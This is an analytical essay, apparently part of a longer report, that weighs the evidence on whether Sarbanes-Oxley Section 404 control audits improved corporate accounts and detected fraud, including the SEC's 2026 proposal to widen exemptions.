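More than a third of small companies admit that their controls don't work, which counts against the theory that compliance is cosmetic. But many of them admit it year after year and change nothing, which is also box-ticking, even if the disclosure is honest. The penalties have been light. In 2019 the SEC fined four companies for control failures lasting seven to ten years, and Whalen and Manyak report fines of between $35,000 and $200,000.

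### Why a falling count can mislead

A company restates its accounts only if it misstated them and someone noticed, so the number of restatements equals the number of misstatements multiplied by the share detected. If 100 of 1,000 companies misstate their accounts and auditors or others catch 30 percent of them, 30 companies restate. If a reform then reduces the number misstating to 80 and raises the detection rate to 60 percent, 48 companies restate. Restatements have risen by 60 percent even though a fifth fewer companies misstate their accounts.

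The early rise in restatements could be an example of this, or it could come from auditors being distracted, as Cunningham alleges. We can't tell which from the restatement count alone.

The same uncertainty affects the later fall in restatements. According to Audit Analytics, the share of companies restating fell from 13.6 percent in 2006 to 4.8 percent in 2020. If companies had misstated their accounts equally often throughout, the detection rate would have had to fall by almost two-thirds, which is hard to believe when inspectors were pressing auditors to do more. A smaller fall in detection is possible, however, and would explain part of the decline.

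The case of the audit firm BF Borgers shows how much restatement counts depend on who audits the accounts. The SEC sanctioned the firm in May 2024, and new auditors re-examined its clients' accounts. Jenkins reports that former Borgers clients filed 41 of the 2024 restatements, in a year when the total rose by 45. The errors in those accounts predated the re-examination. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule Restatements and Related Clawbacks* suggests that the fall in restatements in 2025 may partly reflect the end of this re-auditing.

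The PCAOB's *Data Points* finds that 29 percent of companies with serious restatements between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors in the year before, compared with about 11 percent of all companies. New auditors may find what their predecessors missed, and companies already in trouble may also be more likely to lose their auditor.

Regulators' effort also varies. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall* counts 10 new SEC accounting and auditing actions in 2025, down from 31 in 2024. Because the SEC was bringing fewer cases, it would be a mistake to credit the near-record low in restatements in 2025 entirely to better accounts.

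### How much fraud there is

Congress passed the Act in response to fraud, but most restatements do not involve fraud. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* covers the 5,793 restatements that companies announced from 2013 to 2022. CFO Dive reports that the Center identified fraud in 3 percent of them. The share was about 7 percent among material restatements. The large fall in restatements therefore mostly reflects fewer honest mistakes, and would look much the same whether fraud had halved or doubled.

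These shares are also probably too low. Classifying a misstatement as fraud requires showing intent, which usually takes an investigation, and companies have an incentive to describe misstatements as mistakes. The shares also leave out undetected fraud, which never leads to a restatement.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, used Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists, investors and regulators also looked closely at these companies. Frauds already under way at former Andersen clients were therefore much more likely to be discovered than similar frauds at other companies.

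To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose the extra scrutiny exposes fraud at 9 percent of former Andersen clients, while fraud comes to light at 3 percent of similar companies with other auditors. If both groups had been equally likely to commit fraud, at least 9 percent of the second group was committing it as well, so at most a third of its frauds were caught.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that around 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 14 percent). They treat their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound because new auditors surely missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients too.

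The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If Andersen attracted or tolerated more fraud, the method overstates how much went undetected at other auditors' clients. Even if the assumption holds, the frauds behind the detection estimate began before Andersen collapsed, so the estimate can't show whether Section 404 later reduced fraud or made it easier to catch. But it shows that known frauds were a small part of the total, and that a modest change in detection could hide a large change in fraud.

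### From accounting entries to business decisions

Managers can raise reported profits without breaking accounting rules. The pump company could underestimate how many customers will fail to pay, which raises this year's reported profit. It could also offer large discounts in December to bring forward January sales, cut its research budget, or build more pumps than it can sell to spread the factory's fixed costs over more units. The first method manipulates accruals, the entries that record income and costs before cash changes hands. The others are called real earnings management because they change what the business does.

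Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, measured both kinds of earnings management from 1987 to 2005. They estimated each company's normal level of accruals, given its industry and size, and treated any departure from it as a sign of manipulation. They did the same for operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending such as research and advertising. Heavy discounting produces unusually low cash flow for the level of sales, and overproduction produces unusually high production costs.

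Accrual manipulation rose until the Act passed in 2002 and then fell significantly. Real earnings management fell before the Act and rose significantly afterwards. Companies that barely reached an important profit target, which have the most obvious reason to manipulate earnings, showed the same shift.

This supports the deterrence explanation, since executives seem to have moved away from manipulation that could get them into trouble. But the shift also limits what deterrence achieved. If the pump company discounts its December sales and records them correctly, its controls are effective and it will never need to restate. Its shareholders still get a flattering picture of the year, and they also lose money on the discounts.

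The timing makes it hard to credit Section 404 with the decline. Accrual manipulation began to fall in 2002, about two years before the first control reports. It had also been unusually high just before the Act, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal after the scandals. Researchers also have to estimate what a company's normal accruals would be, so a company whose business has changed can look as if it is manipulating them.

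Even Cunningham calls earnings management perhaps the area of the Act's greatest success. He finds the evidence for its later years mixed.

### What else changed after 2002

Comparing accounts before and after the Act can't isolate the effect of Section 404, because much else changed around the same time, including the Act's other reforms of executives' duties, audit committees and auditors. Such comparisons therefore can't test Cunningham's view that certifications and stronger audit committees probably did more good than control audits because officers, not auditors, usually commit the fraud.

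Some changes began before the Act. In the 1990s, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt campaigned against earnings manipulation, and the stock exchanges started to require independent audit committees whose members understood accounts. When Arthur Andersen later collapsed, its clients moved to new auditors, and the remaining firms saw that an accounting scandal could destroy them. Auditors might have become more careful after that even without Section 404.

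The mix of public companies also changed, which can lower the restatement rate even if no company improves its controls. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have weak accounting and 20 percent of them restate each year, while 5 percent of the other 800 do. In total, 80 companies restate, or 8 percent. If 150 of the weak companies then go private or fail, 50 of the remaining 850 restate, or just under 6 percent, a fall of about a quarter. Ideagen describes a similar effect in its recent control data, where the share of adverse reports is falling mainly because newer companies with weak controls are leaving the market.

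Accounting rules and their enforcement also changed. In 2013 and 2014, for instance, SEC comment letters prompted many companies to correct how they split cash flows between parents and subsidiaries. Whalen and colleagues say these corrections did not affect the consolidated accounts.

The certifications, the PCAOB's inspections and Andersen's collapse affected both small and large companies. The auditor attestation applied only to companies above a certain size, so companies just below the threshold experienced the other changes without it.

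## Comparisons of companies subject to and exempt from the control audit

Between 2004 and 2020, companies with a public float of $75 million or more generally had to obtain the auditor attestation, while smaller companies did not. Companies just above and just below this threshold are probably much alike in other ways, so if those above it publish better accounts, the control audit is a plausible reason. Researchers have compared the two groups since the first control reports.

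### How the threshold works as an experiment

Comparing all exempt companies with all the others would be misleading. Larger companies can afford more and better accountants, and more analysts read their accounts, so they would probably make fewer mistakes even without a control audit. Ideally, researchers would assign the audit at random. The threshold comes close to this for companies near it, because a small change in share price can move a company across it, and share prices change for many reasons unrelated to bookkeeping.

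Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of such a threshold while accounting for company size. Researchers plot an outcome, such as the share of companies restating their accounts, against public float. They fit one line to the companies below the threshold and another to those above it, then extend both lines to the threshold. If only size mattered, the two lines would meet there. Any gap between them is the estimated effect of crossing the threshold. The numbers below are invented.

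| Public float | Control audit required | Share restating |
|---|---|---|
| $55 million to $65 million | No | 10% |
| $65 million to $75 million | No | 9% |
| $75 million to $85 million | Yes | 6% |
| $85 million to $95 million | Yes | 5% |

On average, 9.5 percent of the exempt companies and 5.5 percent of the audited companies restate. Attributing this whole four-point difference to the audit would be wrong, because half of it comes from company size. On each side of the threshold, the restatement rate falls by one percentage point for every extra $10 million of float. At exactly $75 million, the trend among exempt companies reaches 8.5 percent and the trend among audited companies 6.5 percent, a gap of two points.

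Some companies below the threshold still get the audit, which may be because they want it or because they used to be larger and have not yet shrunk enough to leave the category. If 10 percent of companies just below the threshold and 90 percent of those just above it have the audit, crossing the threshold raises the share audited by 80 percentage points. A 2-point difference in outcomes at the threshold would then give an estimated audit effect of 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5 points. Statisticians call this a fuzzy design.

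Comparing companies on either side of the threshold has two weaknesses. A company that holds its float down to avoid the audit is not below the threshold by chance. Companies above the threshold also have to file their annual reports sooner, currently within 75 days instead of 90. The SEC's proposed rule *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites evidence that misstatements temporarily became more likely at accelerated filers after the agency shortened deadlines in 2003. If haste causes errors and the audit prevents them, the two effects could cancel out, and the audit would appear ineffective.

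Restatements are also rare enough that a study can easily miss a real effect, so one that finds no effect may just be too small. With 200 companies on each side of the threshold, the two-point gap in the example amounts to four companies, which could easily be chance. Even a plain comparison of two rates would need roughly 1,400 companies on each side for the gap to be twice its standard error.

Companies below the $75 million threshold were exempt from the management assessment as well as the audit until fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2007. Studies of earlier years therefore compare companies subject to all of Section 404 with companies subject to none of it. From then on, small companies had to make the assessment too, so the comparison isolates what the auditor adds.

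### Studies of the first years

Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) is the best-known early study to use the threshold. The SEC still cites his finding that small companies subject to the requirement had much higher audit costs and lower stock returns than exempt companies of similar size. Iliev also found that they reported more conservative earnings, making less use of accounting estimates to raise reported profits. He concluded that, on balance, compliance reduced small companies' market value.

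The fall in share prices reflects the expectations of investors who had so far seen only Auditing Standard No. 2 and the high start-up costs of compliance. Conservative earnings can also be inaccurate, because an auditor worried about blame may push a client to understate its profits, which misinforms investors.

A 2007 study by Ivy Zhang used the SEC's repeated postponements of the requirement, which gave companies with different fiscal year ends extensions of different lengths, more or less by accident. According to the SEC, non-accelerated filers with a longer extension gained 1.3 percent in market value relative to those with a shorter one. Zhang found no significant difference among accelerated filers, which were much larger (their median value was $509 million, against $22 million for non-accelerated filers). So investors seem to have expected the requirement to be a net burden mainly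 for very small companies.

Evidence on misstatements is more favorable to the mandate. Albert Nagy's *Section 404 Compliance and Financial Reporting Quality* (2010) found that companies complying with Section 404 were less likely to publish materially misstated accounts. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), which Congress ordered when it permanently exempted small companies, cites Nagy among the studies suggesting that the control audit makes restatements less likely.

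Nagy's result probably shouldn't be credited to the auditor alone. The SEC describes research like this as comparing companies subject to both halves of Section 404 with companies subject to neither. Managers who had to examine their controls for the first time may have found and fixed problems without an auditor, as the discovery theory predicts. The result is evidence that Section 404 as a whole improved the accounts, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement required an auditor.

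### What the auditor adds

William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson (2011) examined whether small companies would disclose weak controls without a control audit. They studied small companies' first management assessments, when auditors performed only an ordinary audit of the accounts. Disclosure of material weaknesses rose substantially once managers had to report. They concluded that combining a management assessment with an ordinary audit might be a cheaper way for small companies to disclose these weaknesses.

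Their method could count only the weaknesses that managers disclosed, not those they missed or kept quiet about. Published audit opinions also reveal little about the undisclosed weaknesses. The SEC found only two recent cases in which a company's management assessment and its auditor's opinion disagreed. Either auditors rarely find a weakness that managers haven't, or managers agree to disclose it before publication. The second explanation is plausible, because if managers refused, the auditor would contradict them in the same annual report.

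Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated the cost of undisclosed control weaknesses. They compared how audit fees grew at exempt and nonexempt companies from 2003 to 2014, as Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation* describes. According to the SEC, they estimated that nonexempt companies worth less than $300 million paid an extra $73,165 a year. They then compared the savings from exemption with the losses at exempt companies that probably had weak controls but reported effective ones. Such companies later earned less, and their shares were overpriced in the meantime. They estimated that these losses were larger than the savings.

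Hidden weaknesses can cost more than the exemption saves in fees, even if few companies have them. Ten exempt companies together save about $730,000 a year. If one of the ten has hidden weaknesses (a hypothetical share), the exemption saves money overall only if those weaknesses cost that company less than the combined savings.

Ge and her co-authors had to infer which companies had hidden weaknesses, because nobody observes these directly. Badly run companies also tend to have weak controls and poor profits, and a control audit would not have fixed their products. The estimate of losses is much less certain than the estimate of fees, so the comparison between them is also uncertain.

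In *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (2019), Lori Bhaskar, Joseph Schroeder and Marcy Shepardson compared small companies whose auditors examined both controls and accounts with small companies whose auditors examined only the accounts. The companies with both audits had lower-quality financial reporting. We would expect this if Cunningham is right that control work takes auditors' time away from difficult accounts. It could also result from their shorter filing deadline or other differences between the two groups.

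Jennifer McCallen and three co-authors applied the fuzzy design to companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. They report on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that they found no evidence that the control audit improved the accounts. Companies above the threshold did no better on restatements or abnormal accruals, the usual sign that managers are manipulating their estimates. The accruals result is useful because, unlike a count of restatements, it doesn't depend on anyone detecting an error.

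McCallen and her co-authors also tested whether an auditor makes weakness reports more informative, by checking how well the reports predicted later restatements. Reports from exempt companies were no worse at predicting them than reports from audited companies. Companies with the control audit were slightly less likely to disclose a weakness, which they take as a sign that the audit made companies put more work into their controls. If so, the extra work should have produced better accounts, but they found no improvement.

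The costs, however, were large, and they did not fade with practice, though regulators had predicted they would. Over the whole period, companies subject to the control audit paid 50 percent more in audit fees than exempt companies and had 25 percent higher overheads. Both differences shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about their early levels from 2011, after PCAOB inspectors began pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly. Auditors evidently worked harder when inspectors pressed them, as the model of the auditor's incentives predicts.

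The overhead estimate is hard to believe as a measure of compliance costs. At a company with $10 million of overheads, 25 percent is $2.5 million a year. In an SEC survey of public companies generally, the self-reported cost of the attestation, including staff time and consultants, was about $759,000 in the first year. The estimate may therefore reflect some other difference between the two groups. If so, the companies on either side of the threshold are less alike than the method requires, which also weakens the finding that companies subject to the audit had no better accounts.

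These studies give stronger support to the management assessment than to the auditor's attestation, at least for companies worth around $75 million. Studies of Section 404 as a whole suggest that it improved companies' accounts, while the threshold studies that isolate the auditor's effect find no benefit or even some harm. The main exception is the study by Ge and her co-authors, who estimated losses from weak controls instead of measuring errors in the accounts.

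### Why restatement rates seem to disagree

Regulators more often quote simple restatement rates, which don't adjust for size. GAO compared all companies below $75 million with all companies above it from 2005 to 2011. It found that a larger share of the exempt companies restated in every year except 2005, though the difference was modest. Exempt companies made up 60 percent of all companies and almost 64 percent of those restating, by GAO's count, so they were nearly a fifth more likely to restate than the others.

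Exempt companies' restatements were also somewhat more serious. In 2011, 62 percent of their restatements were minor revisions, compared with 70 percent for companies subject to the audit. GAO also cites a 2009 Audit Analytics comparison of companies that had all reported effective controls. Those without an auditor's attestation restated 46 percent more often than those with one. Unaudited claims of effective controls seem to have been less reliable, although the companies making them were also smaller.

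SEC officials warned GAO that errors might be easier to detect in one group than in the other. If exempt companies' auditors look less closely and miss more errors, the true gap in misstatements is wider than the gap in restatements.

More recent SEC figures seem at first to show almost no gap. The first two rows of the table use management's own assessments, and the last excludes emerging growth companies.

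| | Large accelerated filers | Accelerated filers | Non-accelerated filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective controls, average for 2021 to 2024 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| Ineffective controls in all four years | 0.4% | 4.2% | 24.9% |
| Accounts for 2021 to 2023 later reissued | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Non-accelerated filers, which are exempt, reported ineffective controls more than twice as often as accelerated filers, but had to reissue their accounts only slightly more often. Either their weak controls did little harm, or many of the resulting errors have not yet been found.

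Much of the disagreement between GAO and the SEC comes from how they grouped companies. GAO combined accelerated and large accelerated filers. Combining them in the SEC's figures, weighted by the number of companies in 2024, shows that about 2.3 percent of nonexempt companies reissued their accounts, less than half the rate for exempt companies. GAO also counted minor revisions, while the SEC counted only reissuances.

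Emerging growth companies, a category that didn't exist during the years GAO studied, also affect the comparison. The SEC reports them separately. On average, 14.7 percent of them had to reissue their accounts for a given year. That average includes the SPAC corrections, which pushed the 2021 figure to 31.4 percent, but the rate was still 7.9 percent for 2023. These companies are exempt from the control audit, but they are also young and may still be hiring accountants, which could explain some of the reissued accounts.

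Many of the remaining exempt companies have little or no revenue. The SEC notes that such companies reissue their accounts less often than others, and cites a study of young biotechnology companies by Craig Lewis and Joshua White (2023), who attribute this to simple accounting and a lack of product sales. These companies can lower the average reissue rate for all exempt companies. Suppose half of the exempt companies have no revenue and 3 percent of those reissue their accounts, compared with 7.8 percent of the other half. The average would then be the 5.4 percent in the table, even though the companies with revenue reissue much more often than accelerated filers.

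These rates can therefore support either side, depending on which companies are in each group. They help show where weak controls are common, but the threshold studies, despite their faults, are better evidence of the control audit's effects.

### The 2020 exemption for companies with little revenue

The SEC exempted many low-revenue companies from the control audit in 2020 on the grounds that their accounts were simple. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Narrow Carve-Out to Allow Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies*, Bill Hinman, who headed the SEC division that oversees company filings, argued when the change was proposed in 2019 that these companies were less likely to suffer typical control failures, such as errors in recording revenue. He also argued that investors valued them more for a possible breakthrough than for their accounts.

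The accounting firm EY objected that companies without much revenue still sign complicated financing and collaboration agreements, which are difficult to account for. In comments that Strategic Finance's *The Undoing of SOX 404(b)* quotes, EY warned that without a control audit more of their material weaknesses might go unidentified. (EY also earns fees from control audits, but it is in a good position to know what they find.)

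The SEC approved the exemption by three votes to one on March 12, 2020 (Posner 2020, *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies*). Commissioner Allison Lee dissented, complaining in her *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* that the public had no chance to comment on substantial new analysis in the final rule. One chart appeared to show investors reacting positively when low-revenue companies disclosed ineffective controls. Lee thought such a strange result needed more scrutiny before the SEC relied on the analysis.

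The SEC also added a box to the cover of the annual report where companies indicate whether the report includes an auditor's attestation on their controls. GAO had recommended in 2013 that the SEC consider requiring such a disclosure, because investors might otherwise mistake an exempt company for one whose controls had been audited.

The exemption let researchers study companies that lost the requirement rather than gained it. The working paper *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compared newly exempt companies with those that still needed the attestation. According to the SEC's summary, far fewer of the newly exempt companies obtained an attestation, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the weaknesses that management disclosed or in the quality of their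 accounts.

We would expect this if the attestation had been mere paperwork, but also if the mandate had strengthened companies' internal staff, since the people and procedures it brought in may remain after the auditor stops testing. Controls that an auditor tested last year are unlikely to collapse this year, and the SEC expects any deterioration to be gradual. These companies were also the ones Hinman had identified as having simple accounts, so they are the easiest case for an exemption.

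### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the exemption to much larger companies. Congress exempted companies that are neither accelerated nor large accelerated filers but left the SEC to define those terms, so the agency can change who is exempt by redefining them. The proposal would eliminate the accelerated category. A company would become a large accelerated filer only after its float had been at least $2 billion for two years in a row and it had been filing reports for five years. All other companies would be non-accelerated filers and exempt from the attestation.

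About 81 percent of companies would then be non-accelerated filers, up from 52 percent. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would no longer need the attestation, about 60 percent of those that need it now. All of them would still need a management assessment and an audit of their accounts.

The SEC acknowledges that exempting these companies would probably make their control reports and accounts less reliable. It cites its staff's 2011 finding of "strong evidence" that auditors' work on controls improves disclosure and reporting. But it judges the cost too high for smaller companies, and hopes that cheaper compliance will persuade more companies to go and stay public. It also points out that the companies remaining under the full requirements account for about 93.5 percent of the market's public float.

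Exempt companies can still buy an attestation voluntarily, but fewer than 6 percent did in 2024. The SEC infers that most of them think the cost exceeds the benefit, though it concedes that they may ignore benefits to the wider market. Companies with problems to hide also have the least reason to volunteer, so the voluntary option does little for the investors who most need an attestation.

The research gives little guidance on companies of this size. Most threshold studies cover companies with floats near $75 million, and the 2024 paper covers companies with little revenue. Almost every established company with a float of, say, $1 billion has had to obtain the attestation, so researchers have had no similar exempt companies for comparison. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, a law firm's survey of the public comments, mentions research, submitted in support of the proposal, that found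 no detectable decline in reporting quality after earlier exemptions for low-revenue companies. The researchers cautioned against extending the results.

To fill this gap, the SEC argues that larger companies have better controls and more analysts watching them, so an auditor's tests would add less. But it admits in a footnote that their controls may be better partly because auditors have been testing them. If that testing is an important reason, the low rate of weaknesses at these companies is an argument for keeping the attestation. The figures in the table above can't be used to determine whether it is.

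In his comment letter, law professor George Georgiev (2026) argues that many of the newly exempt companies are not small by any reasonable standard. He lists companies that would initially be exempt only because they have filed reports under their own names for less than five years. One is GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker that General Electric spun off, with a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already has a control audit and was part of a public company for decades. Georgiev also rejects the SEC's figure for the share of the market still covered, because existing rules protect the investors in each company, not the market as a whole. He doubts that Congress meant to let the SEC exempt most public companies when it let the agency define a filing category.

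Investors' organizations are divided. The CFA Institute (2026), which represents investment professionals, accepts simpler rules and lower costs as legitimate goals but warns that very large new companies would provide less external assurance. The Investment Company Institute, the trade association for investment funds, largely supports the proposal but asks the SEC to preserve certain disclosures, according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Backs SEC Filer-Status Overhaul but Wants to Preserve Key Disclosures*.

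The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman expected final rules from the SEC's current program in early 2027, but doubted that all the changes would survive the next change of president (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

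## Whether control reports give warning before errors and fraud come to light

Another way to test Section 404 is to check whether companies whose accounts later proved wrong had reported weak controls at the time, as substantive compliance should lead them to do. In the studies so far, at most about a third of these companies gave investors this warning.

### How many companies gave warning

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts and had control weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. If one of these companies reported effective controls, its managers and auditors had either missed the weakness or kept quiet about it. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, followed 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010, whether or not they ever admitted to a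 weakness.

*The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls over financial reporting* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022), which GAO cites, compares auditors' opinions from 2005 to 2018 on 53 companies that restated and 53 whose accounts stayed clean. All were accelerated or large accelerated filers. The study counts an adverse opinion as a warning if the auditor issued it while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Cunningham gave Congress figures from the Center for Audit Quality on management's reports before material restatements from 2013 to 2022. In these figures, a report counts as a warning only if it cited the issue that later led to the restatement.

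| Study | Companies | What counted as a warning | Share that gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Weber | Restated, and had a weakness at the time | Any material weakness in the control report | 32.4% |
| Rice and colleagues | All 659 that restated | Any material weakness reported before the restatement | 20% |
| Radu and Segalin Zanella | 53 larger companies that restated | An adverse opinion from the auditor | 34% |
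| Cunningham, from the Center's data | Made material restatements | A management report citing the relevant issue | 8% to 26% |

The lower figures partly reflect different ways of counting. Of the 659 companies, 134 had reported a weakness in time, 314 admitted one only when they restated, and 211 never did. Without those 211, the share that gave warning rises to 30 percent, close to Rice and Weber's figure. Including them is debatable, because a restatement strongly suggests a material weakness but does not prove one. The Center's figures are low because its test is stricter. A company that reported weak controls over payroll and later restated its revenue gave a warning by Rice and Weber's definition but not by the Center's.

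Some companies seem to have deliberately left weaknesses out of their control reports. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. Needing capital gives managers a reason not to disclose a weakness, but doesn't make it harder to find. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if they were in poor financial health, had a history of reporting problems, or had recently changed managers or auditors. Warnings therefore came disproportionately from companies that investors already had reason to distrust.

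Clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to report their weaknesses, but Rice and Weber caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. Good auditors prevent many restatements, so a sample of restating companies contains mainly the cases where they failed.

The share of companies that gave warning also fell during the years Rice and Weber studied. They concluded that the drop in reported weaknesses after the first years might not mean controls had improved. Part of the fall in adverse opinions before 2010 may therefore reflect weaker reporting.

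### Weaknesses reported after the fact

Companies nearly always report weak controls after announcing a restatement. According to GAO, 97 percent of control reports issued within a year of a material restatement disclosed at least one material weakness. Cunningham, describing the Center's data, says that 50 to 60 percent of reports cited the relevant issue only after the fact.

For its 2025 report, GAO also drew its own random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Management cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. In GAO's sample of 55 SEC enforcement cases over accounting violations, 47 involved weak controls or materially misleading statements, and 37 of those 47 involved fraud.

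These samples can't show whether control reports predict errors. The 93 companies assessed their controls when they already knew their accounts were wrong, and a material restatement is itself an indicator of a material weakness. GAO also looked only at companies whose accounts were wrong, so there is no way to tell how many companies with sound accounts had equally weak controls. A further problem is that the enforcement figure combines weak controls with misleading statements, which most accounting cases are about.

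Amended reports can also make control reports seem to have given more warning than they did. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 344 companies that reported material weaknesses in their original control reports for 2004 with 56 that did so only in amended reports. Companies that needed to restate were more likely to amend. If a database keeps only the latest version of each report, those 56 companies appear to have warned investors in time. Studies therefore have to use the report that investors could read before the error came out.

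### What a warning is worth

Investors also need to know how often companies with sound accounts report weak controls. Radu and Segalin Zanella found adverse opinions at 34 percent of the companies that restated, which GAO reports was 28.3 percentage points higher than at companies with sound accounts. That works out to 18 of 53 restating companies and 3 of 53 with sound accounts. Radu and Segalin Zanella call auditors "somewhat effective" at raising red flags, which seems fair.

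But half the companies in the sample restated their accounts, whereas the PCAOB puts serious restatements at around 3 percent a year. A warning is less reliable when errors are rare, because many more sound companies might receive one by mistake.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies misstate their accounts and that auditors give 17 of them (34 percent) an adverse control opinion in time. Suppose auditors also give adverse opinions to 38 of the other 950 (4 percent).

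| | Accounts misstated | No known misstatement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse opinion | 17 | 38 | 55 |
| Clean opinion | 33 | 912 | 945 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 55 adverse opinions, 17 (31 percent) precede a misstatement, compared with 33 of the 945 clean opinions (3.5 percent). A misstatement is therefore about nine times as likely at a company with an adverse opinion as at one with a clean opinion. But an investor who relied on clean opinions would have missed 33 of the 50 misstatements. Critics of Section 404 tend to cite these misses, while its defenders cite the higher risk at companies with adverse opinions, and both can be right about the same companies.

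The other 38 adverse opinions need not be mistakes. A material weakness means a material error is reasonably possible, and most such errors don't happen in a given year. The pump company with no backstop for its revenue review deserved an adverse opinion even though the only error anyone found was $180,000. An auditor who distrusts a control will also check the accounts more thoroughly, and may get an error corrected before publication. Some of the 38 companies may have misstated their accounts without anyone noticing. If every adverse opinion were followed by a known error, auditors would probably be waiting until they were nearly certain before criticizing a client.

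Weak controls are so common among exempt companies that reports of them are much less informative to investors. About 40 percent of management-only assessments are adverse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 exempt companies again misstate their accounts, and that 30 of those 50 report weak controls, along with 370 of the other 950. More of the misstating companies give warning, but only 30 of the 400 warnings, or 7.5 percent, precede a misstatement. This may help explain why the Center for Audit Quality concluded that management's weakness disclosures are "not predictive of restatements".

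Guragai and Hutchison (2019), in *Material weakness disclosures and restatements*, matched companies that disclosed weaknesses with similar ones that did not. Disclosed weaknesses were associated with restatements at both exempt and audited companies, but less strongly at exempt ones. Guragai and Hutchison attribute the difference to the auditor's involvement. Company size could also explain it, since McCallen and her co-authors found that, among companies near the threshold, exempt companies' reports were no worse than audited companies' reports at predicting restatements.

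A 2010 study by Feng and Li gives better evidence that weakness reports are informative about errors. They removed cases in which the restatement might have prompted the weakness report. Companies with reported weaknesses still restated more than twice as often as others, according to *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015).

### Whether weakness reports precede fraud

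It was less obvious that control reports would give any warning of fraud by senior executives, who can override the controls. Donelson and colleagues quote Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, who said in 2006 that companies were wrong to think their spending on controls had made fraud less likely. He thought controls could do little once executives colluded.

To test this, Donelson and colleagues (2017) collected 14,093 auditor opinions on controls for fiscal years ending between November 2004 and December 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse. They then looked for accounting frauds that came to light from 2005 to 2010 in government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits. They found 127, and 115 of the cases named the chief executive or chief financial officer. To avoid hindsight, they counted only frauds revealed at least a week after the control opinion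 and within three years of it. The average gap was 526 days.

Adverse opinions preceded 36 of the 127 frauds, or 28 percent. By contrast, companies disclosed material weaknesses after 88 percent of fraudulent restatements, according to a 2014 count by Scholz that the paper cites.

The researchers also matched companies that had adverse opinions with companies of similar size, financial condition and complexity that had none. Fraud later came to light at 2.49 percent of the first group and 0.92 percent of the second, or about 35 cases against 13. An adverse opinion therefore made a later fraud revelation 2.7 times as likely, but about 39 in 40 adverse opinions led to no known fraud within three years. (The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), a press release on the study, puts the number of adverse opinions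 followed by fraud at 127. That is the total number of frauds.)

Weaknesses in company-wide controls predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one account or process did not. Company-wide weaknesses include too few competent accountants, a weak internal audit department and senior managers who set a bad example. In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor issued the adverse opinion, but only five of these frauds were in an area the auditor had criticized.

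This is a problem for a control audit that concentrates on what is easy to document, as Power and Cunningham expected such audits to do. Auditors can easily test whether someone approved an invoice, but finding more weaknesses of that kind would apparently not have given investors more warning of fraud. The competence and honesty of the people in charge matter more and are harder to test. However, Auditing Standard No. 5, which took effect near the end of the period studied, directs auditors to company-wide controls, so later opinions may give better warning.

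The extra attention that adverse opinions may draw from lawyers and regulators is unlikely to explain the whole result. That attention could have exposed frauds that would otherwise have been missed, even if fraud was no more common at these companies. But the researchers found that only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the reported weakness, and leaving those three out did not change the result. Companies with adverse opinions also scored more than twice as high on a statistical measure of suspicious accounts, which uses signs such as unusual accruals and doesn't depend on anyone catching the fraud.

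In the matched comparison, 35 companies received an adverse control opinion and later had a fraud revealed. Of these, 18 received a clean opinion before the fraud came to light, three reported another weakness, and 14 had no further opinion before the revelation. The researchers suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fully fixing the problem. The frauds at the 18 companies with clean opinions took longer to surface, but this is partly because a company gets another opinion only if its fraud stays hidden for another year.

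### The penalty for candor

An executive who knows about a weakness may be safer not reporting it. Rice and colleagues compared what happened after restatements at 134 companies that had reported weaknesses beforehand and 525 that had not. The companies that had given warning usually fared worse. The researchers had expected that failing to report weaknesses might bring more punishment, but they found no sign of it.

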